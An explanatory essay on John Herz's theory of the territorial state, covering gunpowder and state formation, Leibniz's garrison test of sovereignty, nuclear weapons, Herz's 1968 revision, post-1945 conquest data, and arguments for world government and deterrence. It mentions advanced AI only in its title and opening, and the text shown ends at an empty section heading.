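# John Herz's "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State": Weapons Technology, World Government and Advanced AI

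## What did Herz argue in 1957?

In July 1957, the political scientist John H. Herz published "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State", an article in World Politics about how weapons shape political units. Herz argued that European states had lasted for about three centuries because each could keep foreign force out of its territory, and that nuclear weapons had taken this ability away from even the strongest states. He left open what should become of a state that can no longer protect its people. Some writers have answered that only a world government could protect them, and some people now make a similar argument about advanced AI.

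Herz (1908–2005) came from Düsseldorf and wrote his doctorate at Cologne under Hans Kelsen, a jurist whose "pure theory" treated law as a self-contained system of norms. Because he was Jewish, he left Nazi Germany for Geneva in 1935, and he moved to the United States in 1938. That year he published a study of Nazi doctrines of international law under a false name, since his family was still in Germany. He later taught for decades at the City College of New York. Sylvest (2010), in *Realism and international law*, argues that Kelsen inspired Herz deeply but that Herz faulted the pure theory for ignoring the sociological foundations of law. One can read the 1957 article as Herz's search for those foundations, and specifically for the physical fact that had allowed lawyers to treat states as sovereign.

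Herz worked within realism, the family of theories holding that power and insecurity drive relations between states. Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Under anarchy, a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up worse off. Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. He traced it to uncertainty about what others intend, without assuming that human beings crave domination. He kept his liberal values despite this bleak analysis, and van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, call him "a self-professed realist liberal".

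States live with the dilemma partly through the balance of power, in which they combine to stop any state that threatens to dominate. They also use deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence does not depend on being able to block the attack or on owning as many weapons as the enemy. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in the years just after Sputnik, treats confusing deterrence with matching the other side's forces as a basic mistake.

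### From the castle to the frontier

Herz assumed that people will in the long run accept whatever authority can protect them. Political units therefore tend to settle at the size at which they can provide protection, and a new weapon can change that size. In medieval Europe it was small. A lord in a castle or a town behind its walls could hold out against a king for months, so power was spread among many lords and towns.

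Gunpowder ended this arrangement, because cannon could bring down walls that had stood for centuries. Herz quoted the poet Ariosto, who cursed the gun in *Orlando Furioso* as a "base implement of death". Herz compared the despair of knights at the gun with that of his contemporaries at nuclear weapons.

The castle gave way to a larger unit that Herz called the territorial state, which rules a bounded territory exclusively and can defend it against outsiders. A ruler broke the power of the strongholds inside his lands, raised a standing army and put his fortresses along the frontier. The military engineer Vauban built the best-known line of such fortresses for Louis XIV of France. Herz called the ring of defences and defensible ground the state's "hard shell", which gave the interior its impermeability. He adapted the article from the first chapters of a longer manuscript, which became his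 book *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959). Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, reconstructs the argument from the book, where Herz makes territoriality the "existential" basis of the jurisdiction a sovereign claims.

In *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, Mangini and Petroff (2022) give an economic account of this step. They argue that gunpowder made existing fortifications obsolete and raised the cost of defence beyond what small polities could pay, so those polities had to ally or merge. In an alliance, interior cities could shelter behind the border cities without paying their share, whereas a centralised state could tax both. Merging also reduced the length of wall needed. For example, two square territories with one-mile sides need eight miles of wall in total if each defends itself alone, but only six if they join, because they no longer have to fortify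 the side they share.

Gunpowder gave Europe both siege guns and the artillery fortress, which was designed to withstand them, so defence recovered but became more expensive. That favoured rulers who could already collect taxes over a wide area. The cannon did not automatically produce the territorial state. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, an essay that credits these weapons with altering the balance of power within and between states, deliberately avoids the view that technology alone decides political outcomes.

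### Leibniz's garrison test

Herz treated the legal doctrines of statehood as consequences of the military fact. He relied mainly on the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who took up sovereignty in the 1670s because some German princes had their own armies and wanted to send ambassadors as kings did, though all the German princes owed allegiance to the Holy Roman Emperor. Nijman (2004), in *Leibniz’s Theory of Relative Sovereignty and International Legal Personality*, describes how "new" actors were still forcing their way into the European order in the late seventeenth century, decades after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which conventional histories give as the birth of the sovereign state. Leibniz's *Caesarinus Fürstenerius (De Suprematu Principum Germaniae)*, from 1677, redefined sovereignty so that even minor German princes could negotiate as sovereigns.

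Herz drew on a related dialogue that Leibniz wrote in French about the right to send ambassadors. In it, Leibniz defines sovereignty as a lawful and ordinary power to make subjects obey, held by someone whom nobody can constrain except by war. The practical sign of sovereignty is control over garrisons. A prince is independent as long as he is master in his own house and no superior has the right to keep troops there or to take away his rights of peace, war and alliance.

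On Leibniz's test, a prince who has sworn loyalty to the Emperor is still sovereign if he holds his own fortresses with his own soldiers, because the Emperor would have to raise an army and invade to enforce a judgment against him. A prince who has sworn the same oath but must by law admit the Emperor's troops to his chief town is not sovereign, whatever his title, because the Emperor can enforce a judgment by sending an order to the officer already stationed there. The test also implies a minimum size, because a prince cannot keep other rulers' garrisons out of a territory too small to defend.

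Herz expected the objection that this idea of sovereignty was too materialistic. He replied that rulers in Leibniz's day were still establishing their power, often by force, against unruly nobles at home as well as against foreigners, and that the defeated nobles may well have seen the ruler's soldiers as an occupying army. This is a fair defence of the criterion, but it does less to justify citing Leibniz in support of closed, self-sufficient states. Leibniz wanted to weaken the concept of sovereignty enough to make it compatible with allegiance to a universal power, the Empire, and Herz left this part of the theory out when he adopted the military part.

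Herz derived the other rules of the system from defended territory. If no state can force its way into another's territory, none can give another orders, so it makes sense for the law to treat them as equals. International law then marks where one jurisdiction stops and the next begins. Herz's best example is the history of non-intervention. Hugo Grotius, writing during the religious wars of the early seventeenth century, thought that a ruler might intervene in another sovereign's affairs to defend oppressed subjects. Barely fifty years later, Samuel Pufendorf rejected this as a violation of the sovereign's exclusive jurisdiction over his territory and everything in it. In Herz's account, this change in the law followed the completion of the territorial state's defensive shell.

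Stirk writes that Herz also used impermeability to explain why scholars describe international relations both as a society of states and as an anarchy. States that could shut one another out did not need a common ruler, and they were also secure enough to recognise one another's borders and deal on regular terms.

### What kept the system standing

European states fought one another constantly, and their defensive shells did not make them invincible, so Herz had to explain why the losers so seldom disappeared. Part of his answer was the balance of power, since a state that annexed an entire neighbour alarmed all the others. He thought this balance depended on a sense of community among European rulers, and later on shared principles about who had a right to rule, first dynastic legitimacy and then national self-determination.

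In the notes to *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), Herz discussed the apparent exceptions to the European custom of sparing states. The end of the Venetian republic shocked contemporaries because Venice was the first ancient European state to fall to the new policies of annihilation. Austria annexed the Free City of Kraków in 1846 (Herz mistakenly said Russia did), but he called the city a synthetic creation of the Vienna settlement of 1815. Britain destroyed the Boer republics, but "at the very rim of the world", far from the continent where the custom prevailed.

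The Boer case shows how narrow the custom was. Herz accepted that European restraint stopped at the amity lines, so his stable system was regional, and its members conquered freely beyond those lines. Even inside Europe, the rule was less reliable than his word "marginal" suggests. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of Poland, which was neither synthetic nor remote.

After 1918 statesmen tried to give the custom a legal basis through collective security, in which all members promise to resist an attack on any one of them. Herz saw this as an attempt to preserve the territorial state rather than move beyond it, by using the members' combined force to protect each one's frontier. Each member still had to be able to hold out alone until help arrived. He argued that this was why the League of Nations rejected applicants, including Liechtenstein, that lacked the minimum capacity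 for defence. The United Nations paid hardly any attention to whether applicants could defend themselves, and Herz took this as evidence that genuine collective security was in decline.

He thought the scheme had once had a chance of working. In a 1942 article he argued that the sanctions against Italy in the 1930s could have succeeded. In his view, they failed because governments did not see that distant conflicts endangered them too. Stirk reports that Herz believed that by the time governments understood this, the division of the world into two hostile blocs and the destructiveness of nuclear weapons had made the scheme unworkable.

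### Four ways past the shell

Herz named four developments that defeated the territorial state's shell, though he gave them unequal weight: economic blockade, ideological penetration, air war and nuclear weapons. In Stirk's summary, blockade, propaganda and bombing signalled the cracking of the shell, while nuclear weapons "simply by-passed it".

An industrial country depends on food and raw materials from abroad, and an enemy who controls the sea can cut these off by blockade without landing a soldier. The population can then go hungry even though the frontier holds. But a blockade is slow, and a government can respond with rationing, stockpiles and substitutes, or by seizing territory that has what it needs. Blockade makes self-sufficiency more valuable, and the state still relies on its army to defend what remains.

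Ideological penetration works on the loyalty of a state's own people. Herz knew this from his own study of Nazi legal doctrine. He observed that after 1936 German jurists increasingly stressed that states needed to be alike in character, while also claiming a right to intervene in other countries' affairs. This undid Pufendorf's rule and brought back something like the wars of religion, in which a foreign power could count on sympathisers inside the state. But propaganda needs willing listeners, and a state with loyal citizens or thorough police can withstand a great deal of it.

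Aircraft could bypass a country's frontier defences altogether, a danger people had foreseen long before there were aeroplanes. Herz quoted Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, on an army sailing through the clouds, against which "neither walls, nor mountains, nor seas, could afford security". Johnson would gladly have taught everyone to fly if everyone were virtuous, but since they were not, he thought flying would endanger good people. Benjamin Franklin watched the first balloon ascent at Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could afford to cover his country with enough troops to meet ten thousand men coming down from the sky. He hoped that rulers who could no longer guard their dominions might see the folly of war. Both responses, withholding the technology and trusting shared danger to make people sensible, reappeared after 1945.

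Herz had applied the point to Britain in 1942, when he wrote that the average Englishman did not understand until 1940 how the aeroplane had changed his country's position, and that bombing and the threat of invasion then taught him in a few days what twenty years had not. Yet the bombers of the Second World War still had to fight their way in. Suppose that fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroy one bomber in ten on every raid. After ten raids, the attacker has about 35 per cent of his original aircraft left (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Ordinary bombs wear a country down only over many raids, so a defence that stops a tenth of each attack can defeat a whole campaign. Air defences therefore still gave the state a shell, though a thinner one than before.

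If each of a hundred bombers carries a hydrogen bomb, the same defence still lets ninety of them through, and no second raid is necessary. To protect the country, it would have to stop practically every aircraft on the first day. Earlier invaders and air fleets also had to overcome the defending forces, or at least exhaust them, before they could reach what those forces guarded. Nuclear weapons bypass the shell in the sense that an attacker can destroy the cities while the army along the frontier remains undefeated.

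### What "demise" meant

The "demise" in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* is the state's loss of a single function, protection. Herz calls the sovereign nation-state "the basic protective unit" in his opening paragraph and writes that its meaning and function have become doubtful. He did not predict, as the title might suggest, that governments would vanish or that the state would stop taxing, policing and educating its people.

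Herz's argument depended on states in general, not just weak ones, losing the ability to protect their territory. Small states had always been open to invasion, and no one had concluded from this that statehood was finished. In the 1950s, however, even the United States and the Soviet Union, the most heavily armed states in history, could not keep destruction out of their own interiors. In his 1959 book, Herz also made a moral argument about protection. He wrote that international morality had required, at a minimum, that victims have some chance to survive through defensive or protective action if killing them was to be justified. The bomb denied everyone that chance, he argued, as Hitler's death camps had denied it to their victims.

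A critic can object that a state does protect its people if it deters attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis took roughly this view in 1978, and Stirk quotes his judgement that nuclear weapons produce "the equivalent of the primacy of defense". The disagreement is about what counts as protection. A strong enough shell works whatever the enemy decides, whereas deterrence works only as long as the enemy chooses not to attack. Herz used the word "impermeability" only for the shell, and on that definition his claim is hard to dispute. But his premise about authority does not establish whether people withdraw their allegiance from a state that protects them only by threats.

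Herz's dating of the change is less secure than his definition of it. In the book he writes that "with impermeability gone, insecurity is all pervading", but in the next sentence he adds that the same uncertainty between war and peace had existed between the two world wars. As early as 1942, when he could not have known about the atomic bomb, he had foreseen a postwar world of "total suspicion", even if the Allies won. Stirk concludes that these themes predate the atomic age and that Herz later used the bomb to focus them. If Stirk is right, nuclear weapons explain why states became physically exposed, but some of the mistrust Herz associated with that exposure had older and more political causes.

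### Bipolar territoriality

The 1959 book discusses those political causes at greater length. It has a long chapter on bipolarity, the concentration of power in two rival states, alongside the chapter on the new weapons. Herz treated the two as separate developments that happened to occur at the same time.

According to Stirk's account of the book, bipolarity stretched the territorial principle without abolishing it. Each superpower placed bases and garrisons on the soil of its allies or satellites, so the defended perimeter now ran around a bloc. Herz called this "bipolar territoriality". Leibniz's test of sovereignty was whether a superior had the right to station troops in a country. By that test, a country that cannot refuse a stronger power's garrison has lost the mark of sovereignty, even if it keeps its flag and its seat at the United Nations, while a country that invited the troops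 and can send them home has not.

Herz thought the new balance was more precarious and more rigid than the old one. Among five or six great powers, a state that felt threatened could look for a new partner, and a shift by one of them could restore the balance. With only two great powers, no third state was strong enough to make much difference. Kenneth Waltz, who became the most influential realist of the next generation, thought the same structure was more predictable and therefore safer.

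The blocs disagreed about which states existed. They applied different criteria for recognising a government, and in the most likely places for a war (Korea, Berlin and Indochina), the boundary or the state itself was in dispute. Herz wrote that these disagreements had made it impossible to apply the test of whether someone had violated a state's territorial integrity.

Bipolarity alone could still be described in territorial terms, since a bloc with garrisons along its edge resembles a very large territorial state, but those terms could not account for nuclear weapons, which crossed a bloc's perimeter as easily as a country's. The part of the argument about overseas bases dated fastest. Within a decade intercontinental missiles had made the bases less important, and Herz gave this as one reason for calling the 1957 article somewhat rash.

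## Why did Herz revise his argument in 1968?

By the late 1960s the territorial state was doing better than Herz had expected. The European empires had broken up into dozens of new states that guarded their frontiers as closely as the old ones, and no government had handed its nuclear weapons to a higher authority. Herz (1968) therefore withdrew part of his argument in *The Territorial State Revisited*. The editors of Polity, the new journal that published the article, wrote that political scientists are as reluctant as anyone to admit mistakes in print, and that Herz "handsomely retracts some of his previously stated ideas". They added that readers of the historian Arnold Toynbee might think Herz had been right the first time.

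Herz revised his argument partly because the Cold War had changed. Kostagiannis (2014) explains in *Realist conceptualisations of power and the nation-state* that Herz had ended his 1959 book with a two-stage plan. The first stage was a "holding operation", in which the superpowers would mark off their spheres of influence, stay out of each other's, tone down their ideological quarrel and avoid a major war. This would allow time for a "universalist" stage, in which states would dismantle their nuclear weapons or transfer them to a supranational authority. Much of the first stage happened, but Kostagiannis argues that once nuclear war seemed less likely, governments felt little pressure to attempt the second.

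### The case for a new territoriality

By 1968, Herz thought that the self-contained territorial state might revive, which he called the "new territoriality". One reason was what he called the "unavailability of force". The superpowers mostly wanted to keep what they had, and they reserved their nuclear weapons for a last resort. They also hesitated to use conventional forces, because a small war might escalate into a nuclear one. A country that could not have stopped either superpower therefore had more freedom to act than its weakness suggested.

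Stirk also lists the falling value of foreign bases among Herz's reasons for expecting a revival of the territorial state. A superpower that can launch intercontinental missiles from its own soil needs airfields abroad less, so a host government can more easily ask it to leave. This restores the host's sovereignty by Leibniz's garrison test, but it does not make the host safer, since the same missiles can reach its cities. The United States continued to station large forces in West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so the trend was weaker than it looked in 1968.

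Decolonisation removed another threat to small territorial states. In Kostagiannis's summary, the old empires had expanded to become self-sufficient, and they depended on military superiority and the absence of nationalism among the people they ruled. By the 1960s, new technology had made imported raw materials less vital to a state's survival, and nationalism had spread through the colonies.

Herz thought that nationalism strengthened defenders much more than conquerors, and he gave Israel and Vietnam as examples of nations that had held out against superior power. An invader would now face a population as nationalistic as his own. The invader also had less to gain, because a modern economy could give its people security and welfare without more land. In 1959 Herz had asked states to give up "exclusivist nationalism", arguing that it was futile to cling to the territorial state when it could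 no longer protect anyone. But by 1968 he counted nationalism among the reasons the territorial state had lasted.

This reversal rested on a broader view of legitimacy. In 1957 Herz had tied people's allegiance mainly to military protection, but in 1968 he described the nation-state as "providing group identity, protection and welfare". A government that cannot stop a missile can still run schools and pensions, keep order and represent a nation. If people value those things enough, the state can keep their loyalty, and therefore its authority, after its hard shell has gone.

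### What he withdrew and what he kept

In 1968, Herz withdrew his forecast that something larger would replace the territorial state, as the territorial state had replaced the castle. He still held that a state cannot physically shield its people, and he added that newer technology also gave outsiders indirect ways into a country. According to Kostagiannis, Herz had first thought it a passing stage that states kept their frontiers intact while their interiors were exposed, but he now accepted that it would last.

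In 1976 Herz complained that some readers had taken "demise" to mean that the nation-state was about to disappear, which he said he had never predicted. The 1957 article supports him on this. But he also called that article "somewhat rash", which suggests that it did contain some kind of forecast.

Herz ended the 1968 article gloomily, writing that "the pessimistic conclusion that it is almost too late" for new territoriality seemed to impose itself. He no longer expected supranational government to follow if the territorial state failed, and named "genuine, raw chaos" as the alternative. Stirk centres his reading on this passage, while Kostagiannis concludes that for Herz the nation-state had secured its existence. The phrases they rely on are only a page apart. Herz seems to have thought a revival was possible and desirable without being confident that it would come.

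Some of his doubt was about the new states themselves, which he described in another 1968 essay as "often synthetic and nonviable units". He thought the gap between their legal equality and their actual power had reached "fantastic proportions". Ten years later he added that population growth and migration to the cities had made formerly self-sufficient people dependent on governments that could not provide for them. Western states had earned loyalty through welfare, and he feared most poorer states would skip that stage.

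### More states, and smaller ones

The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has had 193 since 2011. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues report in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* that the average territory of an independent state halved over the twentieth century. Europe had about sixty states in 1816 and roughly a third as many by 1914, after the unifications of Italy and Germany. The number rose again as empires collapsed. Kadercan (2024) reports in *Explaining the territorial trap* that imperial or colonial governments ruled more than 60 per cent of the globe in 1900, about 40 per cent in 1920 and still more than 20 per cent in 1960.

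These figures fit poorly with the mechanism Herz proposed in 1957. If political units settle at the size at which they can protect people, far more destructive weapons should have produced larger units, but units became smaller. Herz could answer that no state is large enough to protect people against hydrogen bombs, so large states lost their military advantage and other motives, such as nationalism, could shape borders. That answer is reasonable but probably not a full explanation, because Cederman and colleagues date the downturn in average size to the first part of the twentieth century, before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

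Later events have supported the 1968 article more than Herz's original argument. Most of the new states still exist, including many that he would have called nonviable. But their survival does not show that they govern well or keep their people safe, which was his concern when he wrote about welfare.

Holsti (2000), in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality as an International Institution*, found the combination Herz had described: technology had made borders more open to surveillance, goods and ideas, while legal and emotional attachment to fixed territory had never been stronger. Holsti also questions Herz's starting point, arguing that eighteenth-century states were generally much more permeable than states are now. No two neighbours agreed on a modern border, drawn as a line on a map, until 1718. This objection applies to Herz's argument only in part, because Herz meant permeability to armies,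 whereas Holsti includes the movement of people, goods and ideas.

### Conquest since 1945

Political scientists call it violent state death when a foreign power ends a state's independence by force, as happened to Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940. The essay *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* reports that such deaths almost stopped after 1945. Which cases count as exceptions depends on the definition. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths, although the United States wanted to replace their governments and did not change their borders.

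Smaller conquests continued. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data and found that attempts to take parts of states had remained far more common than earlier studies recognised. Before 1945, a conqueror typically started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic known as the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated seizures of this kind set off many of the wars since 1945.

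Low rates of state death support Herz's revised view that the state would survive as an institution. They are poor evidence of physical protection, because they mostly reflect an absence of attacks, and a country that no one attacks may be unable to defend itself. Altman's finding about garrisons bears more directly on the hard shell. It suggests that troops stationed in an area still discourage small land grabs, so the frontier defences Herz described retain some value against soldiers, though none against missiles.

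Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and in February 2022 tried to take the rest of Ukraine. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. Ukraine's army kept the invaders out of Kyiv while Russian missiles struck cities hundreds of kilometres behind the front. The Ukrainian state survived that first assault even though it could not shield its interior, which is very close to the condition Herz described in 1968. The invasion also showed that Herz had been too quick to assume that wars of territorial expansion were over.

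### Why did states last?

Nuclear deterrence, discussed in the next section, may explain why the superpowers and their close allies did not invade one another. It does less to explain why many states with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally survived. It also did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, a nuclear power.

Nationalism better explains the number of states. Cederman and colleagues start from the nationalist doctrine that the borders of states and nations should coincide. They map both and look for places where a nation lives under foreign rule or where a border divides it. In their account, such mismatches make border change and war more likely, and secession best explains the growth in the number of states. They fault realists for treating nationalism only as a source of strength within existing borders. Herz's 1968 article is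 open to the same criticism, because he saw how nationalism helps people resist conquest but underestimated how often it makes their neighbours want to conquer them. Ukraine fits the doctrine imperfectly because, as Cederman and colleagues acknowledge, Putin has sought control of the whole country, not just its ethnic Russians.

The remaining possible explanation is the norm against conquest, the rule in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter that states must not take territory by force. *The Return of Conquest?* credits this norm with the sudden drop after the Second World War. It traces the norm partly to Woodrow Wilson, the American president during the First World War, but concedes that Wilson found territorial integrity easier to defend because the United States had already finished its own conquests.

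Altman doubts that the norm explains much of the decline in large conquests. If states had come to regard taking territory as wrong in itself, small seizures should have declined too, but seizures of thinly populated, undefended places did not. He concludes that states have been avoiding actions likely to start a war, and that large conquests have declined because war has.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) finds that, in the developing world, state death became less likely after 1945 only for "territorial contenders", groups that govern territory without recognition as sovereign states. This is another problem for the norm explanation, because a norm among sovereign states should protect recognised states first. The norm's date is also disputed. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, examines cases of non-conquest among the imperial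 powers of the nineteenth century. If the norm is that old, it is harder to credit it with a drop in state death that came only after 1945.

The three explanations are hard to separate because their causes appeared at almost the same time. The atomic bomb and the Charter both date from 1945, and most of the colonies became independent within the next thirty years. Under any of the three, we would expect few conquests of whole states. Small seizures are ambiguous too, because a government that chooses an almost empty island may fear a wider war or may want to avoid ruling a hostile population, and the data don't distinguish between these motives. The comparison with earlier centuries is also unreliable. Kadercan points out that the standard datasets on war leave out much colonial violence and so make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was.

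States' motives for seizing territory are just as hard to determine. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain which disputes have escalated since 1945. They suggest that states often seize territory to be seen doing so, and that officers looking for advancement are often behind the attempt. Their findings seem to contradict those of Cederman and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Altman and Lee ask why a particular dispute turns into a seizure, often of a very small area, while Cederman and colleagues ask what has redrawn the political map since the French Revolution. Nationalism could have produced most of today's borders and still be a poor predictor of whether a state will occupy a particular uninhabited reef.

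## Does a state that cannot defend its territory need a world government?

Many writers of the early nuclear age did not expect states to last long once they could no longer keep destruction out. They reasoned that a world government would have to protect people instead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for world government using much the same history as Herz. In a 1954 passage that van Munster and Sylvest quote, he wrote that the reasons for creating national governments were now reasons for creating an international one. He thought its opponents were repeating what "turbulent barons" could have said against kings in the fifteenth century.

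The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, gives the name nuclear one-worldism to the view that humanity can survive nuclear weapons only by fundamentally changing the political order of the world. Some people who hold this view reject a world government, because they fear it would become a despotism nobody could escape. The argument of those who want one has four premises:

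1. States exist to protect the people inside them.
2. No state can now protect its people by its own efforts.
3. Political units grow to the size at which protection is possible.
4. That size is now the whole planet.

Some people conclude that humanity needs a world government to survive, and others conclude that it will get one. The two claims are easy to confuse because, in Herz's history of the castle and the territorial state, the political unit that people needed did eventually appear.

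Protection is one purpose of states, but as Herz accepted in 1968, it is not the only one that earns people's loyalty. If protection means blocking an attack, no state can protect its people alone. Deudney adds a danger that Herz did not know about in the 1950s. In the 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the continents for several years, ruining harvests. Scientists still disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, but it could cause famine even in countries that stayed out of the war.

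The claim about size is weaker. The average state shrank over the twentieth century, and the claim does not account for the fact that kings mostly enlarged their realms by defeating other lords. The modern equivalent would be a war for control of the world, which a world government is supposed to prevent. According to Deudney, the American writer James Burnham was willing to accept such a war and wanted the United States to use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government. Herz saw this danger before the bomb existed. In a 1942 article that Stirk quotes, he wrote that growing interdependence had made the powers struggle "to dominate the world in order to be secure from the world".

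Political units can also merge peacefully. In Mangini and Petroff's account of the gunpowder age, small polities merged to share the cost of defending themselves against outsiders. A world government would have no outsiders, so it could not offer its members this advantage. Its size would not protect them either, so it would have to control who has the weapons. If a rebellious province seized some, everyone would be exposed again. Safety therefore depends on controlling the weapons, and whether only a government can do that is a separate question.

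### What Herz himself proposed

Deudney writes that almost all the early nuclear one-worlders thought nuclear security required a world state, and he cites Herz's 1959 book in support. Stirk describes a more cautious Herz, who wanted the superpowers to respect the existing lines between them and appealed to a universal interest in survival. Herz's own words mostly support Stirk's reading, though they partly support Deudney's.

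The 1959 book sets out the "holding operation" first and universalism only in the last chapter. In divided countries such as Germany and Korea, Herz wanted each side to respect the existing line without waiting for an agreement on its legal status, and to accept that the other was committed to keeping the part it held. In the 1970s Herz welcomed the policy of the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, who recognised the borders in eastern Europe in practice. Herz compared this policy to Locarno, the 1925 agreement in which Germany accepted its western borders.

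Herz's universalism was the idea that people who understood the nuclear danger would come to see humanity as a single group. He expected this to come from "a revolution in minds and attitudes", and he thought discussing the details of a more integrated world structure was "theoretical and detached from present realities". He also complained that existing plans for supranational government took too little account of nuclear weapons. Years later, when the political scientist Richard Ashley credited him with defending moral principles, Herz objected that his universalism rested on "global survival interests, not on unselfish moral principle".

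The later stage of Herz's plan allowed for a supranational authority over nuclear weapons, so Deudney has some grounds for including him. But Herz never drafted a constitution for it, and he had been wary of world rule since before the war. In 1939 he warned that a world in which one power had subdued all the others would remain a system of domination. He added that his generation could still understand why Thomas Hobbes, after living through a civil war, had wanted to give all power to a single sovereign.

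Later still, Herz imagined supranational agencies that would act within states and so help restore them, which is closer to rescuing the territorial state than to replacing it.

### A world society before a world state

Hans Morgenthau, the most influential realist of Herz's generation, thought that a world state was necessary but not yet possible. In Deudney's summary, Morgenthau believed that people would first need a world identity comparable to nationalism. The review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* describes how much this has baffled scholars who think of Morgenthau as the founder of realism. In 1965 the political scientist James P. Speer II attributed Morgenthau's position to "theoretical confusion". Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* called a world state ultimately necessary, Speer pointed out, but elsewhere Morgenthau wrote that world government could not peacefully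 resolve the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. These statements are compatible, because a world state could be necessary in the long run even if the conditions for creating one did not yet exist.

Morgenthau argued that a government can keep the peace only among people who will accept its decisions even when they lose. World federalists often pointed to the thirteen American states, which gave up much of their sovereignty under the Constitution of 1787. Morgenthau replied that the Americans were already a community when they wrote the Constitution.

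In *The Realist Case for Global Reform* (2011), one of the books reviewed in the essay, the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that other realists of the period, including Herz, shared this view. In his reading, they were open to a world state in the long run and objected mainly to building it before there was a society that could hold it together. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers asked for more than Herz, who wanted people only to recognise their own long-term interest. Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers thought international institutions would remain an idle hope until individuals had changed morally.

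Herz's historical account gives a reason to doubt that a society has to exist before its government. Early modern European rulers broke the nobles by force before their subjects felt like a nation, and their successors spent generations teaching people a common language and loyalty. A world government could perhaps create a world society in the same way, but it could not safely coerce a member that had nuclear weapons, so it would need far more consent at the start than a seventeenth-century king did. Morgenthau's condition is therefore more convincing for a world state than it would have been for France.

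### Eggs instead of billiard balls

Deudney argues that states made vulnerable by nuclear weapons should restrain one another's most dangerous weapons without creating a larger state above them. Realists often compare states to billiard balls, which knock against one another without breaking. Deudney writes that nuclear weapons have turned Herz's hard-shelled states into eggs, which need something like an egg carton rather than "a bigger billiard ball".

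Deudney came to this view partly because the world federalists had reached an impasse. They wanted a government strong enough to disarm the great powers, and they proposed many checks and balances to keep it from becoming a tyranny. None of these seemed reliable, since a government that strong would be hard to resist.

Under Deudney's alternative, states would first declare all their enriched uranium and plutonium, stop producing plutonium and produce less enriched uranium. Inspection would be manageable because the world's whole stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium and its radiation makes it detectable. States would then dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild them at heavily protected sites. The sites would be alike in every country, and members of the union would monitor one another's. A leader who decided to use nuclear weapons would first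 have to build them, which would give others time to object. Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse. No international body would own any weapons, and members could leave the union.

The strategist Thomas Schelling raised a serious objection to plans of this kind in 2009. He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, many countries would have plans to rebuild them at top speed, and that in a crisis each would fear coming second. Deudney's identical, well-protected sites partly answer this objection, because a state that rebuilt first could not easily stop the others from following. But inspectors would also have to be confident that nobody had hidden any finished bombs, since even ten, which matter little against a state with thousands, could be decisive against a state with none.

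### The case for deterrence

The realists Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and John Mearsheimer reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that deterrence can keep a state safe even if it cannot defend its territory, provided that enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. For example, a country with undetectable missile submarines could retaliate even after losing every city, so an enemy that knows this has no reason to attack.

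A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even if it is not very credible. Suppose a government would gain 10 from attacking a neighbour and lose 1,000 if the neighbour retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the government thinks the chance of retaliation is only 5 per cent, its expected loss is 50, which is five times the gain. Attacking would be worthwhile only if it thought the chance was below 1 per cent.

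Waltz went furthest, arguing in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war less likely, since even a small arsenal means an attacker would lose more than it could gain by conquest. Jervis stressed the effect on the security dilemma. A state with a secure retaliatory force does not become much less safe when its rival builds more missiles, so it has less reason to build more of its own. Mearsheimer expects states to keep competing for advantage, but Stirk quotes his judgement that the superpowers would probably have feared each other more without nuclear weapons.

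In 1993 Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, and advised it to keep a deterrent against Russia. Ukraine gave up the weapons by 1996, and Russia has since invaded it twice. This supports Mearsheimer only in part, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine might not have been able to make the weapons usable.

Deterrence does not require an authority above states, because each state makes its own threat to retaliate. The argument is strongest for an all-out attack on a nuclear power's homeland. A threat of nuclear retaliation over a remote island is much harder to believe, and the chance of retaliation could easily fall below 1 per cent.

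The superpowers also behaved less calmly than Waltz's theory would suggest. They built tens of thousands of warheads, which they did not need if a small secure arsenal is enough. Deudney notes that strategists who treated nuclear weapons as one more kind of weapon, to be ready for use in war, often had more influence on nuclear states' policy than those who wanted them only for deterrence.

### Guessing without end

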